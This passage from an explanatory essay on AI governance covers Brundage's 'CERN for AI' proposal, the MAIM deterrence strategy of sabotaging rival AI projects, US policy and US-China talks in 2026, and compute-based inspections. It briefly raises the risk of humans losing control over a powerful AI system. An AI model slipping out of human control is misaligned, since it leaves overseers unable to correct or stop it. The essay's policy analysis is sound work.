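The plan and the 2025 argument fit together well only if China joins. A coalition without China might still build a large lead, but trying could cause the crisis that Brundage fears. It could reduce that risk by staying only slightly ahead and concentrating on safety, but it would then lose most of the extra time that a large lead would provide. Brundage and Werner don't mention a CERN for AI in their article. They recommend that the United States and China agree on commitments that each can verify, probably by tracking the use of compute. Both countries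 would then keep their own frontier projects.

### Deterrence as an alternative

In a joint paper, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, also oppose a Manhattan Project. They imagine a compound in the American desert, full of chips and leading researchers, that China could watch by satellite and attack. They don't believe China would wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the technology. They treat a CERN for AI as another version of this "monopoly strategy", but mostly set it aside because policymakers have shown less interest in it.

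*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would try to gain dominance that way. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

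Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Brundage and Werner that a bid for dominance is likely to provoke a reaction, but they rely on the threat of that reaction to keep the peace. Their approach wouldn't require rivals to trust each other or run a laboratory together, but companies would keep racing below whatever level of capability triggered an attack, and governments might disagree about what that level was.

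Deterrence also fits badly with Brundage's first step. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which could lead to nuclear war. Level 5 security, with the protection against sabotage that Brundage also wants, would bring that situation closer. If China were outside the project, better security would protect the model from theft but leave a frightened Chinese government with only its most dangerous options. This is another reason to bring China in early, or at least to let it see what the project is doing.

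The history of the original Manhattan Project gives some support to Brundage's argument about breathing room. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, its scientists worried that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. That is close to the one in a million that Brundage offered as an example for public debate. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so no rival was about to finish first. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten.

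### American policy in 2026

The American government has talked about a national AI project but has not created the one the Commission wanted. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which TRT World describes as a national effort to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents. But the mission's purpose is scientific discovery, and the companies still build frontier AI separately.

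In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register (2026), names "global AI dominance" as a goal and promises to collaborate with the private sector. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies had until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.

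On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its aim of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton leads the task force, and its other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission.

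The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but didn't discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

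This policy shares the Commission's national aim and gives intelligence and defence officials a large role. But the companies hold on to their own compute and secrets and keep competing, so it lacks the central direction of a Manhattan Project and the breathing room that Brundage hopes to get from a merger. Early access and incident reports could still help either kind of project, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are building can't direct them or make credible promises about them to other countries.

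In 2024 Brundage thought it was too early to say whether Trump would want the US to pursue AI without other countries. He pointed out that Trump seems to like striking deals, and that a deal on AI could be the most important in history. When Trump announced the task force, he said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not mention foreign governments.

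## Would rivals join, and would inspections work better?

Brundage says governments would have several reasons to join a CERN for AI. A rival's military AI would make up a smaller share of the world's total, so members would face a smaller threat and could spend less on countering it. Developing countries, which worry about missing out on AI altogether, could get a firm promise of access. Some governments might join early to please an ally, and others would want to help write the rules.

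The security argument holds for members, but a large country outside the project would see its share shrink, which might lead it to join or to build faster.

Brundage thinks joining might protect companies from being nationalised or regulated out of existence if people came to see the industry as reckless. Companies might also join to make money. Nvidia could perhaps sell chips that export controls would otherwise block, and energy suppliers and builders would get work on huge secure sites. Others might join for prestige, and some might simply think it was the right thing to do, as companies have in wars and pandemics.

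These reasons look weakest for the companies the project needs most. The leading developer would give up the largest advantage, and fear of regulation is only a reason to join if regulation is likely. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (early 2026), Brundage complained that industry lobbying had watered down California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that new political action committees were fighting stronger laws. A company that expects to defeat such laws doesn't need to join the project for protection from them. The prospect of sales to China has also faded. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. He said the Chinese were trying to build up their own supply.

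An American exemption from antitrust law wouldn't bind European or Chinese regulators, so a worldwide merger would need permission in several places. Getting it would be slow, but governments could make public oversight a condition of their approval.

### Who would join, and when

Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning. He would bring in its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) early, because the first step depends on close cooperation on security. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter because of their place in the chip supply chain, and he wants some kind of partnership with the European Union. He thinks the project could still achieve a lot with only a few members, and that hesitant countries could start as observers.

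Brundage thinks China can't stay outside the project for long, because it is strong in AI and Taiwan is central to chipmaking. He admits that trust between the US and China is very low or non-existent, but he sees a serious possibility that both would take part if the members carried out the security work well and openly.

Security is awkward to build with one group of countries and then share with another. China would be joining a project whose security measures American intelligence had helped to design and test, and the United States would be letting Chinese engineers study those measures. In his 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage partly answers this by suggesting that secure chips may be so hard to get right that researchers have to attack the designs openly, in the scientific literature. The United States and China would then either both have good security or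 both have bad security. This would help with the chips, but much less with the guards, vetting and buildings.

### The Baruch Plan

An earlier attempt to share a dangerous technology failed over similar suspicions. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and license and inspect the rest. No great power could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, objected to the inspections and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

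Brundage concedes that his proposal is a lot like the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way. He points out that his is narrower, since it covers only frontier AI, whereas Baruch's authority would have controlled or inspected all nuclear fission. The narrower scope would leave less to inspect, but frontier systems are also the ones governments and companies least want to share.

Brundage also counts on AI's origins in private companies, which have foreign customers and staff and may find it easier to work across borders. But involving companies also means more parties have to agree. In 1946 the US government alone could offer up the whole American bomb programme, but no American president could so easily offer up the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

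The chip supply chain is a better reason to think inspections would work. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of a machine costing about $100 million that is essential for advanced chips. As far as Brundage knows, every component of a nuclear weapon has more than one possible supplier, and North Korea built its weapons comparatively cheaply. A bottleneck like ASML makes it easier to spot a secret project and cut off its chips. But it wouldn't have settled the quarrel of 1946, which was about who would disarm first and who would decide on punishments. It could even make that quarrel worse, because ASML is in a country friendly to Washington and China is trying to end its dependence on the company. Brundage's gradual, conditional commitments better address who goes first, since nobody would give up much at once.

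### Could an outsider overtake the project?

In the early years, no international law would stop a country outside the project from building frontier AI. Members would monitor such countries through the espionage they already use. Brundage suggests that the project's own AI could help by checking chip sales data and by searching public information for signs of a rogue project, such as a group of scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

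Brundage thinks outsiders are unlikely to win if what matters is relative capability, or how far one project is ahead of another. They would need a breakthrough that the project's researchers hadn't already made and that outweighed the project's advantage in compute and all its unpublished methods. He finds that implausible because so much of the world's talent would be working on the project.

For now, the evidence on compute supports Brundage. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the Chinese site would take about two and a half years to match what the American one can do with today's methods.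 This comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. Still, a project that pooled several of the largest American sites would start with an even bigger lead.

But a lead matters much less if the danger depends on an absolute threshold, a fixed level of capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as the ability to design new biological weapons. A second group could then do the same harm two and a half years later. After four years of progress at the same rate, reaching the threshold would take a sixty-fourth of the original compute, and far more groups could afford it. The project couldn't prevent this by staying ahead, and any leak of its methods would let others reach the threshold sooner.

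It could use the time to prepare defences, and Brundage notes that some of these, such as physical protection against germs, don't depend on AI. The world has done little of this so far. In the triage post, Brundage writes that governments gutted public health programmes in 2025. Nobody invested heavily in lowering the price of far-UVC (ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms) or committed in advance to buying large amounts of vaccine.

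How much a lead in AI is worth also depends on whether it would let a country safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead wouldn't, because the defender could still destroy some of the invader's cities, if necessary with bombs smuggled in beforehand. He worries more about terrorists and other small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, China has less to fear from an American lead than many people assume, which might make it easier to bring into an agreement. But the worst danger would then come when models became capable enough to help such groups. Brundage's plan handles that kind of threshold badly, because the extra time the project would have for its own safety work wouldn't stop a terrorist from using somebody else's model.

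### Inspections instead of a merger

If many developers will eventually reach a threshold, the rules for it need to cover all of them. This is one reason some people prefer an "IAEA for AI", a body that would inspect large AI projects as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Critics of the CERN idea go further and call it a distraction. They argue that governments might fund a new laboratory to try to catch up with the companies, but that this would do little for safety. They think a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause would do a lot, but they don't expect the companies to accept it. In their view, the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, so they want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an agency to check compliance.

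An agency would almost certainly be easier to set up than a merger, because companies could keep their customers and most of their secrets. However, the nuclear precedent doesn't quite fit the proposed order, because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it much of its inspection work. And if inspectors only check red lines, companies can keep racing up to them. Knowing that their rivals were doing the basics would ease the pressure on them a little, but far less than Brundage hopes a merger would.

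Brundage supports an IAEA for AI, but he doesn't think it would be enough. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, he says the agency would need access and credibility. Inspectors would know where the biggest data centres were, make sure nobody removed chips or carried out model weights on a thumb drive, and audit AI systems against agreed standards. The staff would be highly international and would stick to establishing the facts. He expects compute to be much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because there is only one ASML and one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips.

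The real IAEA arguably had both qualities, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed. Brundage explains part of this as a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can detect large-scale uranium enrichment more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. Similarly, AI inspectors may well be able to track the ten largest data centres but find it very hard to track the top thousand. They might also fail to notice when a company switches off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

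They might also have very little time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to ensure that Iran would need about a year to build a bomb if it decided to, which would leave time to negotiate. Brundage thinks this "breakout time" could conceivably be hours or even seconds for some important changes in AI, though nobody knows. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors might be fast enough to help.

Iran is a slightly unfair test of inspections, because the United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018. Brundage thinks the deal could plausibly have prevented the crisis if it had still been in force. So the case mainly shows that inspections need a political agreement to support them. A CERN for AI would also need such an agreement, and it would need inspectors because its members would want to know that nobody was running a secret project.

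### What Brundage has worked on since

Brundage's later work focuses on that agreement and how to check it. In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", his 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that current policies are likely to cause an international crisis. One possibility is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can follow, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also fears a strike by a country that thinks its rival is about to pull ahead, AI-assisted terrorism, and the loss of human control over a powerful system.

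To avoid this, he wants governments to agree on minimum standards, verify them and reward compliance. He looks for standards that suit both the United States and China. For example, neither wants the other to lose control of its AI, and both would like to secure the five to ten most capable projects against theft. For models whose weights are secret, he suggests testing whether getting a dangerous capability out of the model costs more than creating that capability by other means. If it doesn't, the developer should give notice before releasing the model.

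Verification would start with compute. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so if a country can show what most of its chips were doing, it has only a limited amount of "dark compute" left for a secret project. The limit would have to be strict, because in a country with a million advanced chips, an unexplained 3% would be 30,000. DeepSeek built R1 with at most tens of thousands, though a frontier model probably takes many more now. Brundage also warns that inspectors can't tell from a chip count who really controls the chips, what the chips are doing or how good the training methods are.

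The incentives include early access to commercial products for those who comply. Those who cheat could lose their supply of chips or have their existing chips switched off remotely. They could also face trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, military threats. China would hardly accept American control of an off-switch, which revives the 1946 argument over who decides on punishments. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, doubt that ordinary arms control can work, because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine both countries' secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, perhaps by giving them distinct hardware. Such a cartel is closer to Brundage's original coalition than to a universal treaty.

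Sarah Kreps, who prefers a fast and open race, thinks AGI itself could calm international politics by simulating crises and showing leaders how rivals might interpret their actions. Her argument depends on governments knowing roughly how far their rivals have got. Brundage's evidence suggests that competition makes developers cut corners. It may also make them more secretive, in which case the race would be fast but not open. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage forecasts it for the end of 2027. If he is right, the wait for AGI that she wants to shorten will be short anyway.

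By early 2026 Brundage's aims had become more modest. He wrote in the triage post that the only realistic goal was to "80/20" AI policy, removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower technology would have allowed. He runs AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of frontier companies. The American laws of 2025 made companies publish a safety policy, but the policy could be bad, and no outsider had to check that they followed it. There were too few qualified auditors for hundreds of companies, so he wanted to start with the top few dozen at most. He agreed that the 70th most capable company might be dangerous within a year or so, but he was trying to make sure that audits covered the 7th. That is a sensible use of scarce auditors, though it leaves the problem of absolute thresholds largely unsolved.

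Neither the 2025 chapter nor the triage post mentions a CERN for AI. Like the CERN proposal, the organisation Brundage was thinking of starting in 2024 would have looked for ways to let sceptical outsiders verify that an AI system is safe without making it less secure. AVERI fits the part about verification. Brundage hopes at best to avoid the worst outcomes, so he probably doesn't expect the industry to merge soon, but it is unclear whether he has given up the idea or only set it aside.

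### The talks of 2026 and the time left

The United States and China have started to talk about some of these risks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI.

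After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

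This is the sort of common ground Brundage hoped to find, and a working alert channel could help prevent a flash war. But neither country has agreed to inspections or limits on compute, let alone a joint project. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the US government tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

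Recent forecasts disagree about how long governments have to act. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development a lot. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

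The IAEA took about three and a half years to open after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and CERN took even longer to found. At that pace, an institution proposed in early 2027 would open in 2030 or 2031. That would be early enough if Erdil is right, but several years too late if Brundage or the AI Futures Project is right. By the end of 2027, governments could realistically have auditors in the leading companies and better records of where the chips are. A few companies might also begin to pool small amounts of compute without waiting for a treaty, provided their governments first resolved the antitrust problem.
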